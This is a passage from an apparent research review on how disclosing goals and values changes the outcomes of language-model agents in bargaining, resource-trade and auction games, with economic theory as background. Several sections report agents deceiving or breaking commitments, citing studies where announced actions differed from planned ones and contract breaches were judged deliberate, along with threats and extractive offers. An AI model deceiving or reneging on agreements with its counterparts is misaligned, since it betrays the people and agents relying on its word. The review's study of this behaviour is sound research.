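| 0.5 | 74.0% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| 0.8 | 77.4% | 84.1% | 57.5% | 58.1% |
| 1.0 | 87.4% | 90.6% | 69.4% | 64.4% |

Pairs with conflicting goals and a constant partner gained the most. Their efficiency rose from 78.1% to 89.0%, and their overdraw rate fell from 11.2% to 3.8%. Yet they reached the joint optimum in only 23.8% of rounds. The published rates imply that 58 of their 80 rounds were valid but not optimal, and that pairs earned about 90% of the best possible total in those rounds on average.

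### A compromise worth 27 out of 29

One of the competitive scenarios, which Yao and colleagues label gen_012, suggests why a pair might stop just short. The agents have these projects:

| Project | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 stone → 9 points | 3 gold → 1 point |
| b | 3 stone and 2 gold → 4 points | 1 wood and 3 stone → 9 points |
| c | 1 wood and 2 gold → 1 point | 2 stone → 4 points |

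Both agents want stone, but there are only ten units, and either agent could earn 27 alone by using nine of them. Yao and colleagues give the requirements and a compatibility ratio of 0.54, but not the payoffs of the possible splits. The calculation below uses their budget, stock and two-resource limit, and assumes each agent makes the best use of its share.

| Division of the stone | First agent | Second agent | Total | Efficiency | Product of rewards |
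|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to the first, none to the second | 27 | 2 | 29 | 100% | 54 |
| None to the first, 9 to the second | 2 | 27 | 29 | 100% | 54 |
| 6 to the first, 4 to the second | 18 | 9 | 27 | 93% | 162 |
| 3 to the first, 7 to the second | 9 | 18 | 27 | 93% | 162 |
| 5 each | 9 | 13 | 22 | 76% | 117 |

To reach the joint optimum, one agent has to give up nearly everything, leaving the stone to its partner and earning 2 points from gold. Splitting the stone six to four lowers the pair's total by only 2 points and gives the worse-off agent 9. This compromise falls short only because each agent is limited to two resources. If each could buy all three, the same split of the stone would allow rewards of 19 and 10, which equals the optimum's total of 29.

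The 18/9 compromise is also hard to call a mistake. Neither agent can do better unless the other does worse, so two agents that each maximise their own reward could reasonably stop there. It has the highest product of rewards in the table, which makes it a Nash bargaining solution if an annulled round counts as no agreement. As with Bill and Jack's barter, the Nash solution differs from the joint optimum because the parties cannot pay each other. The optimum rate still counts the compromise as a failure, just as it does the equal split.

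The equal split, however, is a mistake, because both agents could do at least as well if the second agent took seven units of stone and the first took three. Real agents sometimes made this mistake. In the last round of one private-goals game with the same project requirements as gen_012, one agent proposed taking six stone and leaving four. Its partner asked for six instead, explaining that it could then run a project twice for 18 points. Either proposal would have given the pair 27 points, but they settled on five each, which is worth at most 22.

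When agents with conflicting goals were shown each other's goals, efficiency rose by about 7 percentage points and the optimum rate fell by about 4. Two effects could explain this. Disclosure may lead pairs to replace 5/5 splits with 6/4 splits, which would raise efficiency in those rounds from 76% to 93% without changing the optimum rate. The optimum rate would fall if disclosure also made an agent less willing to accept 2 points because it could see that its partner would earn 27.

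The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Yao and colleagues do not report how often informed pairs chose each split. The explanation also cannot apply equally to every competitive scenario. In gen_062, a deal that gives each agent 9 points totals 18, one short of the optimum. In gen_104, however, a division of 12 and 9 reaches the optimum of 21, so the agents can compromise without lowering the total. The researchers have released the game records, which would show whether informed pairs missed the optimum mainly in scenarios where a fair split lowers the total.

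Pairs with fixed projects and a constant partner could have reached the optimum fairly by taking turns. In gen_012, if each agent earns 27 in two rounds and 2 in the other two, both finish with 58. If they instead choose the compromise and take turns getting 18 and 9, both finish with 54. Taking turns requires the agent that goes without first to trust its partner to step aside later. In the main experiment, the higher reward went from one agent to the other every round in only 2.2% of games with fixed projects. Taking turns is impossible for an agent that meets a different opponent every round, which is what the prompt told agents to expect in the changing-partner games.

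### Smaller interventions

In the 12-game variant that also showed each agent its partner's reward function, pairs reached the joint optimum in 64.6% of rounds, compared with 50.0% under ordinary transparency. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that knowing a partner's incentives helps.

This is plausible, but 64.6% of 48 rounds is 31 rounds, which is seven more than half. It is also unclear what the variant added. An ordinary project description already lists the points per run, and the published prompt template has only a placeholder for the opponent's projects. If the main intervention revealed full descriptions, as the researchers say it did, each agent could already work out what its opponent would earn from any split.

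Yao and colleagues also tested two changes to the instructions that left the goals private. They used a weaker pair of models, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5, in 20 games with conflicting goals. In one version, they told the agents to begin each round by sharing their projects, including the rewards, and asking their partner to do the same. With this prompt, overdraws fell from 28.7% to 17.5%, and the optimum rate rose from 20.7% to 28.8%.

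The other prompt told agents to reason about their partner's undisclosed goals and likely projects. The optimum rate fell from 20.7% to 16.3%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the extra deliberation distracted agents from carrying out their own plans. But the difference is only three or four rounds out of 80, so it is safer to conclude that the prompt did not help.

### Do planning and commitment explain the rest?

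Yao and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is "joint plan formation, commitment, and execution" rather than missing information. They describe it as a failure of grounding, the process by which people in a conversation make sure they understand each other well enough to proceed. They acknowledge, however, that their experiment does not separate grounding failures from rational defection.

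The results for fully compatible goals are the best evidence for their view. Neither agent has to sacrifice anything in these scenarios, so neither a conflict over shares nor the attraction of an 18/9 compromise can explain a shortfall. Hidden goals cannot explain one either, because informed pairs knew each other's goals. Yet these pairs reached the optimum in only 103 of 160 rounds. They overdrew in eight and made valid but inferior purchases in the other 49. In each of those 49 rounds, at least one agent earned less than it could have, with no benefit to its partner.

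Simple mistakes might explain why agents miss the optimum. In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-5 mini reached the optimum in 86.9% of rounds with compatible goals, while two copies of Qwen 3.5 Flash did so in 43.8%. Qwen may be worse at coordinating, or it may be worse at repeatedly finding good purchases during a conversation. One success per scenario in the solo test does not rule out the second possibility. A better test would have each model choose both agents' purchases many times and record how often it errs.

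The doubling of the anchoring rate is weaker evidence than it appears. Yao and colleagues calculate the rate only over valid rounds that missed the optimum, and disclosure changed which rounds those were. A pair that repeats a 6/4 split in gen_012 gives up 2 points out of 29, and one agent would have to lose 7 or more for the pair to recover them. A pair that repeats a 5/5 split gives up 7 points for no good reason. Both repeats count equally toward the anchoring rate, so it could rise because informed pairs settle on good compromises and keep them.

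This cannot fully explain anchoring. In the main experiment, pairs anchored more when their goals were compatible (46.0%) than when they conflicted (28.3%), even though compatible pairs could have improved their plan without either agent losing. Informed agents may also fail to use what they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), negotiators often identified the other side's priorities early but did not reliably use them to gain an advantage.

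The AI judge's label for broken agreements doesn't distinguish between agents forgetting their promises and deciding to break them. It is also only moderately reliable. On 40 rounds that humans had labelled too, how well the judge's labels matched theirs scored 0.63 for broken agreements and 0.53 for misaligned mental models, where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A fall from 37.5% to 1.0% is too large to be labelling error alone, but a change from 14.8% to 13.8% is evidence only against a large effect.

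In studies of other games, agents often seem to break their word on purpose. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded each agent's private plan, public announcement and final action. When an agent's action differed from its announcement, the agent had usually planned the difference in advance. Where deception was most common, this was true in over 90% of cases. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had agents negotiate contracts as customers and suppliers, then decide whether to honour them. A preliminary AI-assisted analysis of their reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' breaches and 55.6% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate. Agents broke contracts at similar rates whether the terms were hard or easy to meet.

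These rates don't apply directly to the resource game, because breaking a promise benefits an agent only in some games. Shi and colleagues found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another. In the resource game, an agent that takes more than its agreed share often causes an overdraw and loses everything.

In one game with the gen_012 projects, Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed the 18/9 compromise, in which it would take six stone and some gold and Sonnet 4.5 would take four stone and some wood. Sonnet agreed and placed its order first. Qwen then noticed that three runs of its best project would earn 27 points, and announced that it would take all ten stone. It told Sonnet to "focus on wood and the remaining stone", although no stone would remain. Both scored zero. Because Sonnet's order was already final, Qwen could not have gained by asking for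 more than six stone. Qwen's private notes contain no plan to cheat, and in them it assumed that Sonnet could still get its stone. Yao and colleagues are right to treat this as a failure to keep track of the agreement.

Holding out before a deal can make sense for an agent told to maximise its own reward, even if it sometimes ends in an overdraw. If the agent convinces its partner that it will order nine stone, the partner must choose between 2 points and an annulled round. In one game, an agent offered to take six units of a resource if its partner promised to take only four, and threatened to buy all ten otherwise. The partner gave in. Disclosure may help an agent choose such threats, because it can see how little its partner would settle for.

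The published interventions change what the agents know or how they talk, but leave their selfish objective in place. Yao and colleagues could test how much that objective matters by giving both agents full information and telling them to maximise the joint reward. Any remaining shortfall would have to come from errors in reasoning, planning or execution, since neither agent would gain by holding out.

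One pair of small models is also a narrow basis for a general claim. In the main experiment, the choice of partner mattered about as much as disclosure. With conflicting goals, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini reached 79.8% efficiency together, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each played a copy of itself. Yao and colleagues did not test flagship models or pairs of a human and an agent.

Some independent support comes from programming, where the agents have no rewards to compete for. *The Specification Gap* (2026) split a coding task between two agents, gave one a preference for storing the shared data in lists and the other a preference for dictionaries, and varied whether they could see the code that sets up the data. Even when both agents saw this code and were told to preserve it, their opposing preferences lowered performance by 15.7 percentage points. Across the conditions, the need to coordinate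 lowered performance by 15.7 to 19.8 points and hiding the code lowered it by 11.2 to 15.3, so coordination was the larger problem here too, but the missing information had nearly as much effect.

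## Can more disclosure make the joint outcome worse?

Showing agents each other's goals raised the joint payoff in Yao and colleagues' resource game, but it can lower the joint payoff in other games, even when the information is true, free and available to everyone.

### Why free information can hurt

A person who decides alone cannot lose from free information, because she can ignore it. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for every such person, whatever she has to decide. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, restate his answer that this holds exactly when the second source is a garbled version of the first, meaning one that could be produced from the first by adding noise or leaving out detail. A ranking of a person's preferences is a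 garbled version of the exact values, since anyone who has the values can work out the ranking, so a lone decision-maker never has reason to prefer the ranking.

This reasoning can fail when other people also act on the information. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel illustrate this with a card game from *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003). A card is equally likely to be red or black. The first player names a colour aloud, then the second player does. Each gets $2 if they name the same colour. Otherwise, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

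When neither player has seen the card, the second should contradict the first, because an even chance of $6 is worth more than a certain $2. Each then expects $3. If both see the card before they guess, the second player will always name the true colour, so the first gets $2 for naming it too and nothing for naming the other. Each ends up with $2. Both would prefer that neither had seen the card, but neither can gain by being the only one to ignore it.

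| Who has seen the card | First player expects | Second player expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | $3 | $6 |
| Both players | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| The first player, in secret | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| The first player, and the second knows it | $2 | $2 | $4 |

If the first player peeks in secret, he benefits, because he names the true colour and the second player contradicts him and loses. If she knows that he has peeked, she copies him, and he does worse than if he had never looked. In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) argued that comparisons like this mix up two different games. He treated the two situations as parts of one larger game with incomplete information, and proved that a player cannot end up worse off when he alone becomes better informed.

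More information is safe in some games. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it. Other researchers have extended Blackwell's result to teams whose members share one objective. Bassan and colleagues describe a class of games in which more information benefits everybody, because a single outcome is best for all the players. Bargaining fits none of these categories, because the parties both want a deal but disagree about its terms.

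*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varied how much language-model agents could observe of one another. More information helped the group in games where each agent's preferred choice also benefited everyone, and hurt it in games with free-riding or congestion. The effects did not grow steadily with the amount of information, and the experiment tested only one population of models. It concerns what agents observe during play, so it is only indirect evidence about disclosed goals.

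Information can also do harm if it arrives before people insure each other. Suppose a wet summer would give one farmer 100 sacks of grain and her neighbour none, a dry summer would do the reverse, and both are equally likely. If they agree in spring to share, each is certain of 50 sacks. If a reliable forecast comes out before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so before the forecast each faces an even chance of 100 sacks or nothing. The total harvest is the same, but both farmers are worse off if they dislike risk.

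Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that risk-averse traders would pay someone who knew the future not to reveal it until they had traded. The conclusion changes if people can still alter what they produce. If the farmers could plant a different crop after hearing the forecast, the larger harvest might outweigh the lost insurance. Hirshleifer also found that information could be very profitable for one trader who had it alone but worthless to a community that only exchanged existing goods, because the trader's gain (value capture without value discovery) would come entirely at the expense of others.

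### The three games and how to score them

Erdogan and colleagues tested how far similar problems arise among AI agents. They used ten models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash from Google, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Grok 4.3 and 4.7 from xAI. In the main experiments, they had each model play against copies of itself and prompted every agent to maximise its own gain.

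| | Resource trade | Bargaining over one item | Double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least information | Own values | Own value or cost | Own value or cost |
| Coarse information | Also the other agent's ranking of the resources | Also an assurance that a profitable price exists | Also the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs |
| Full information | Also the other agent's exact values | The exact cost and value | Everyone's exact values and costs |

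In the trade game, agent A has between two and six units of one resource and a single unit of the other. Agent B has the reverse, and each prefers the resource the other has more of. They can see each other's stocks and have eight messages to agree on an exchange without using money. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller have two, four or six messages to settle a price. In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and stops when a bid falls short of the asking price. Each successful pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices.

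The researchers selected these markets for particular features. For example, they dropped bargaining cases with no profitable deal and built most of the trade markets so that one agent had more to gain from a tough demand. The averages therefore measure how models respond to certain situations, not how often disclosure would help or hurt in an ordinary market.

The researchers scored each game with three measures. Realised performance, *W*, is the score of the final outcome. For trade and auctions, it equals efficiency. For bargaining, it is the Nash score from the desk sale, which is 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal. Candidate quality, *Q*, is the score of the best opportunity that arose, on the same scale. In trade and bargaining, that is the best proposal that would have left neither agent worse off than no deal. The realisation gap, *L* = *Q* − *W*, is the part of that opportunity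 the agents failed to realise.

This example uses stocks and values from their trade design. A has three units of X and one of Y, and values each X at 45 and each Y at 55. B has one unit of X and three of Y, and values each X at 95 and each Y at 5.

| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Share of maximum | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 X for 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 | 100% | 8,100 |
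| 2 X for 3 Y | 75 | 175 | 250 | 83% | 13,125 |
| 1 X for 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 | 67% | 9,600 |

Suppose B offers three Y for three X. A counters by offering only one X for the three Y, and B accepts. The best proposal was worth the full 300, so *Q* is 100%. The final exchange was worth 200, so *W* is 67% and *L* is 33 percentage points.

A can make its counteroffer much more easily with exact values than with a ranking. From the ranking, A can see that B prefers X and that an equal swap would benefit both. But A cannot tell whether B would give up three Y for one X. With the exact values, A can calculate that B would still gain 80.

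### Exact values and tougher trades

Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the other agent's gain and the joint gain. In markets where B had more opportunity to make such offers, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation with rankings and 1.50 with exact values. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.63 with rankings and 1.13 with exact values. Across all 90 trade markets, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 obtained lower joint gains with exact values than with rankings, while Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.3 obtained higher ones.

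| Model | *W* with rankings | *W* with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 had almost no joint gains left to find once they knew the rankings, so exact values could do little except help them bargain harder. Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna were missing more than a quarter of the possible gains, which left plenty of room for better proposals. GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers when it had exact values, but its joint gains still rose, so the number of such counteroffers is a poor guide to joint gains.

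Erdogan and colleagues' confidence intervals capture differences between markets but not how much a model's results might vary if it played the same market again, so the smaller differences between conditions should be read with caution. All the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and they might respond differently if they reasoned for longer.

The drop in joint gains did not necessarily make the division less fair. In the markets where B had more scope for extraction, sharing exact values instead of rankings raised the gain of the GPT-6 Sol agent in B's role by 11.1 points and lowered that of the agent in A's role by 22.5 points, measured as a share of the maximum joint gain. B has more scope in these markets because its preferences are milder, and for the same reason it gains little from a complete swap. The market design implies that complete swaps would give A an average of 77% of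 the total and B 23%. GPT-6 Sol scored nearly perfectly with rankings, so its deals must have been close to complete swaps. Exact values would then have moved A to about 54% and B to about 34%, with the remainder lost.

Erdogan and colleagues associate full disclosure with less equal gains, but this shift seems to have made the average division more equal. Similarly, in the worked example, exchanging two X for three Y gives up 50 points of joint gain, yet it is the Nash solution, as the 18/9 compromise was in the resource game. A fall in *W* is a real loss, but it does not show that the informed agents bargained badly.

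### More deals on worse terms

When the agents bargain over the price of a single item, disclosure can affect only whether they agree and how they divide the gain. It had a large effect on both when two copies of Grok 4.7 bargained with six messages.

| Grok 4.7, six messages | Assurance only | Exact cost and value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 100% |
| Nash score among agreements | 0.89 | 0.17 |
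| *W*, counting no deal as zero | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| *Q* | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| *L* | 0.08 | 0.80 |

A Nash score of 0.89 corresponds to a split of about two-thirds to one-third, and 0.17 to about 96% and 4%. With exact numbers, one of the agents nearly always proposed a balanced price, but they hardly ever settled on it. Their joint payoff still improved, because they no longer lost any surplus through failed deals. Disclosure therefore made the outcome worse only when the score rewards an even split as well as a larger joint gain.

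GPT-5.1 followed the same pattern with four messages. Its agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3%, while the score among agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. But when the models had six messages, seven of the ten had a higher *W* with exact numbers, including GPT-6 Sol, whose *W* rose from 0.71 to 0.83. The exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

Lopsided deals are easiest to explain when there are only two messages, with one agent naming a price and the other accepting or refusing it. In the desk sale with late delivery, a seller who knows that the buyer's limit is 100 can ask for 99, because the buyer gains nothing by refusing. A seller who knows only that a profitable price exists would take a serious risk by asking for that much. GPT-5.1 sellers that moved first received 68.8% of the surplus when assured only that a profitable price existed, and 97.3% when given exact numbers.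 When the buyer moved first, the same change in information reduced the sellers' share from 27.4% to 0.4%.

With six messages and exact numbers, GPT-5.1's sellers received 74.5% of the surplus when they moved first and 32.6% when they responded. Several other models also divided the surplus far more evenly when they could exchange more messages. Under full information, the score among agreements rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six for GPT-6 Sol, and from 0.24 to 0.92 for Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7's results changed little, and its sellers still took 98.7% of the surplus with six messages when they moved first.

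The advantage may come from making the last price offer rather than the first. The final message can only accept or reject, and every negotiation has an even number of messages, so the agent that starts also makes the last possible offer. GPT-5.1 seems to have used this position. In six-message games between copies of the model, 17 of 30 negotiations with exact numbers reached a last offer, and the proposer raised its demand in 13 of those. With the assurance, 5 of 30 reached a last offer, and the proposer raised its demand in 2 of those. Games with an odd number of messages would help separate the two explanations.

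Moving first also mattered when only one agent had the exact numbers. In two-message games that the seller started, informing the seller alone raised its average gain above the coarse condition for all ten models. In games that the buyer started, it left the seller no better off, and sometimes worse off, for nine of the ten. A seller who can only accept or reject a price needs to know only its own cost, so the buyer's value is of little use to it. However, the comparison is flawed because both agents' information differed from the coarse condition: the uninformed agent was not assured that a profitable price existed. The seller may have done worse because the buyer, without that assurance, made a lower offer.

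*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, also found that the effect of complete information depends on the game. Complete information improved both efficiency and fairness when a seller and a buyer negotiated over a product. It reduced both when two agents bargained over how to divide a sum of money, but apparently only if they could send each other messages. Messages helped in that game when information was incomplete, so the harm seems to come from combining them with complete information.

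### Auctions that price out good trades

Disclosure reduced joint gains most in the auctions. Erdogan and colleagues found that nine of the ten models achieved smaller joint gains with exact values and costs than with rankings, while Gemini 3.7 Flash improved.

| Model | *W* with rankings | *W* with exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
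| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Suppose a buyer values a good at 90 and the seller's cost is 40. They submit prices blind, with no second chance, and would trade at any price between 40 and 90 that they both named. If both know these figures, the seller can see that the buyer could pay 80, and the buyer can see that the seller could accept 50. If the seller then asks for 80 and the buyer bids 50, they lose a trade worth 50. If they knew only each other's rankings, each would have to worry more about demanding too much, and so would demand less.

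The submitted prices fit this explanation. With exact numbers, sellers in every model priced further above their costs, and buyers in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. The harm was greatest in markets with the most surplus to divide. Where even the least valuable efficient trade was worth 35 to 50, nine models completed fewer trades and Sonnet 5 completed the same number. Where that trade was worth only 2 to 8, several models completed more.

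*Q* stayed above 99% for every model under both kinds of disclosure, and Erdogan and colleagues conclude that agents can identify efficient trades but set prices that prevent them. The conclusion about prices is well supported, but the one about identifying trades is too strong. In the auctions, *Q* measures what the matched pairs could have gained, whether or not their prices were compatible. It will be high whenever buyers with higher values bid more and sellers with lower costs ask for less, which agents can do without identifying any trade.

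Decades ago, the economist Vernon Smith observed a related problem in experiments with people, which Kimbrough and Smyth (2018) describe in *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*. The competitive price, where supply meets demand, would have given one side of the market all the gains. Prices usually settled there when values and costs were private, but less reliably when traders could see everyone's and tell how unequal the result would be. Smith thought that sellers held out for more, and that buyers gave way either out of fairness or for fear of missing a deal.

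Kimbrough and Smyth ran new markets of this kind with four buyers and four sellers over five rounds. Prices converged fairly well despite complete information, unless some traders had enough market power to move the price by withholding units. In those cases, complete information seemed only to change how traders divided the gains. These traders heard each other's bids and could learn from one round to the next, whereas the AI agents had one attempt and saw nobody's price. Part of the AI agents' loss may therefore come from the sealed, single-round format, and running an auction with several rounds would show how much.

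Erdogan and colleagues also ran 15 auctions in which all agents had the rankings and only one side also had the exact numbers. Every agent's prompt identified the better-informed side. In all four models tested, sellers received a smaller share of the gains when only buyers had the exact numbers, and a larger share when only sellers did. Giving both sides the exact numbers lowered joint gains for the GPT models and Grok but raised them for Gemini.

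The auction losses also appeared when different models played each other. Erdogan and colleagues paired GPT-5.1, Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3 in all six combinations and had each model play both roles. Exact numbers reduced the share of the possible gain that each combination achieved by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. This was true even of the three combinations with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had benefited from exact numbers when it played itself. Testing a model against copies of itself can therefore give a misleading picture of how it will behave in a mixed market.

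### When exact information helps

The losses described above are relative to coarse disclosure, and disclosing rankings can still be better than disclosing nothing. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, two agents negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, such as the price, delivery time and warranty. Giving both agents a ranked summary of the other's priorities raised their combined score from 1.096 to 1.148, an improvement of less than 5%, on a scale where each agent scores 1 for its ideal contract. The study did not test disclosure of exact values.

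Exact values become more useful when there are more goods to trade. With two resources, the agents' rankings are enough to show that an equal swap benefits both. With ten, an agent has to decide which resources to include, and a transfer adds to the total only if the receiver values that resource more than the giver does. A ranking of one agent's preferences does not show whether that is the case. If the agents swapped everything they had in plenty, they would reach only 43–72% of the maximum joint gain, because in some transfers the giver would lose more than the receiver gained.

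In Erdogan and colleagues' ten-resource markets, exact values improved the best proposal for all ten models and the final outcome for nine; GPT-6 Sol's outcome barely changed. GPT-5.1, which had lost 8.8 points from exact values in the two-resource markets, rose from 63.8% with rankings to 80.4% with exact values. This test used only 12 markets, built from six basic designs, and in all of them B started with more scope for extraction. Adding resources also changed that scope, so complexity may not be the only cause.

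Longer conversations can replace some disclosure. In six of the two-resource markets, Erdogan and colleagues extended the conversation from two messages to twelve. GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 percentage points when each agent knew only its own values, compared with 2.8 when both had full information. Eight of the ten models improved more with the least information than with full information, presumably because they could ask about what they hadn't been told.

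Exact numbers also help when the surplus is small. In one negotiation between two copies of Sonnet 5, the item cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer. Both were assured that a mutually profitable price existed, but not told the range. The seller asked for 70 and then 55, and the buyer accepted 55, although it had written in its private notes that it would lose 13.6 and should reject the offer. The experimenters' safeguard blocked the deal. Sonnet tried to accept a loss-making price in 8 of 90 negotiations under least information and 5 of 90 with the assurance, but never with exact numbers.

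When the surplus was 15 or less, exact numbers raised the average Nash scores of all six combinations of different models by between 7.7 and 77.7 points out of 100. When the surplus was above 35, the three combinations that included GPT-5.1 lost between 13.3 and 28.4 points, while the other three gained between 1.7 and 8.8. Agents with little to divide mostly need help finding a deal. With a large surplus, they can find one more easily, and exact numbers have more influence on how they divide it.

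The mix of models also mattered in trade. Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, which both benefited from exact values when playing themselves, gained 10.8 to 23.8 points when paired with each other, depending on which agent had more scope for extraction. The pairing of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points whenever one agent had more scope, and was almost unaffected when the scope was equal. Part of the loss came from slightly worse proposals, and the rest from failing to carry out good ones.

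A mediator can use exact values without giving them to the negotiators. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models in the 30 two-resource markets where B could extract more. A third copy of the model received the information each condition allowed, with instructions to maximise the total gain. It proposed one exchange, which each agent privately accepted or rejected.

When the agents negotiated for themselves, all four models did better with disclosure of rankings than of exact values, but when a mediator made the proposal, exact values gave the best results, close to the maximum. With disclosure of rankings or less, direct negotiation did better than mediation, because the agents could learn from each other's messages while the mediator had to propose an exchange from what it already knew.

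The mediator may have succeeded because it had a different objective from the negotiators, or because the agents could no longer make counteroffers, rather than because it was the one that received the information. In the worked example, A would have to accept a gain of 30 from the complete swap or get nothing, so it could not hold out for 75 or 120. A mediator given the same values but told to favour one side might produce much less equal deals. In a real market, the mediator would also have to ask the agents for their values, and they might have reason to lie.

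## Who gains when only one side knows the other's goals?

Sometimes only one side learns the other's goals, as when a buyer learns the seller's limit from a leaked message or better research while his own limit stays hidden. In several experiments, AI agents that knew the other side's limit or priorities gained nothing from it, or did worse than agents that knew only their own, although bargaining theory usually predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus.

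### Why the informed side should win

Suppose a buyer values a desk at 100 and can make the seller one final offer. He knows only that her cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 80. The seller accepts an offer of *p* with probability (*p* − 20)/60, and the buyer gains 100 − *p* if she does. His best offer is therefore 60, which she accepts two-thirds of the time. If he knows her cost, he can offer slightly more than her cost, and she will always accept. The table shows the average gains over all possible costs.

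| | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer does not know the cost | 26.7 | 13.3 | 40 |
| Buyer knows the cost | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Learning the seller's cost nearly doubles the buyer's gain and leaves the seller with almost nothing. Their combined gain also rises, because the buyer no longer misses deals with sellers whose costs are above 60. One-sided disclosure can therefore make bargaining more efficient at the expense of the party who discloses.

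This prediction depends on who makes the offers. In the two-message games of Erdogan and colleagues, informed sellers gained when they named the price but usually not when they responded to the buyer's price. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) mention another reason for the same prediction, which is that an informed party in a longer negotiation can delay agreement to signal that its position is strong.

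### Schelling on the uses of ignorance

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) doubted that knowledge and skill always help a bargainer, and argued that a party often gains by being unable to concede. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would then lose money overall at any higher price, so a seller who learns of the bet must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

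Ignorance can have a similar effect. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter in a culture where a certain oath makes an offer final. If both sign oaths to incompatible prices, they lose the sale. If one of them cannot receive letters, the other's oath will not deter them, so the other has to hold back. Likewise, a person who does not understand a threat cannot give in to it. Schelling thought "genuine ignorance" might be a better defence than pretended ignorance because it is more convincing. But it works only if the other party recognises it in time. Otherwise, the threat goes ahead and both sides lose.

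Schelling was writing about ignorance of threats and commitments, but his reasoning can extend to reservation prices. Suppose a seller wrongly believes that another buyer would pay 90 for her desk, so she refuses anything less. The present buyer knows that her cost is only 40, but this helps him little if he cannot change her mind. Since the desk is worth 100 to him, he may as well pay 90.

Experimenters later confirmed Schelling's conjecture in a take-it-or-leave-it game. A proposer chose between two offers, one of which always paid the proposer more. Chance determined whether that offer also suited the responder, who always knew the result. Proposers earned more when they did not know whether the offer suited the responder, presumably because responders are less willing to punish greed that might be accidental.

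### People who knew both prizes

Whether information helps a bargainer can also depend on what arguments it lets them make. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) set out to separate the effects of what information was known and who knew it. Two players bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize. The prize was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If they did not agree in time, neither could win anything.

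In theory, the size of the prizes should not matter, because each player can win only their own prize or nothing and so wants as many tickets as possible. The Nash solution gives them 50 tickets each, because it does not depend on the scale of either player's payoffs. The experimenters varied whether neither player, one player or both knew the two prizes, and whether it was common knowledge who knew them.

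Players who knew only their own prizes usually agreed on something close to an equal split. The outcome depended mostly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. If so, that player could argue for equal expected winnings instead of equal tickets. This would mean taking 80 of the 100 tickets, since an 80% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of $20 are both worth $4 on average. Agreements in these games clustered around both 50–50 and 80–20. The $20 player had no comparable use for the information, since mentioning the prizes would only have invited the other player to ask for more.

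About 10–20% of the games in these experiments ended in disagreement, although theory predicts none. Disagreements were more frequent when it was not common knowledge who knew the prizes. A player with a $5 prize who asks for 80 tickets may seem merely greedy to a partner who does not realise that the player has seen both prizes.

These experiments only partly show what happens when a bargainer discloses a reservation price, because the $5 player learned of a reason to ask for more but did not learn the least the other player would accept.

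### AI agents that lost by knowing more

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested what AI agents do when they know the other side's limit. Two copies of a model negotiated the price of an everyday product, such as a bag of rice. They played the split-the-difference game, but with up to six rounds and a message alongside each price. Each agent knew either the other's exact limit or only the range it came from, and each model played 80 games for each of the four resulting combinations.

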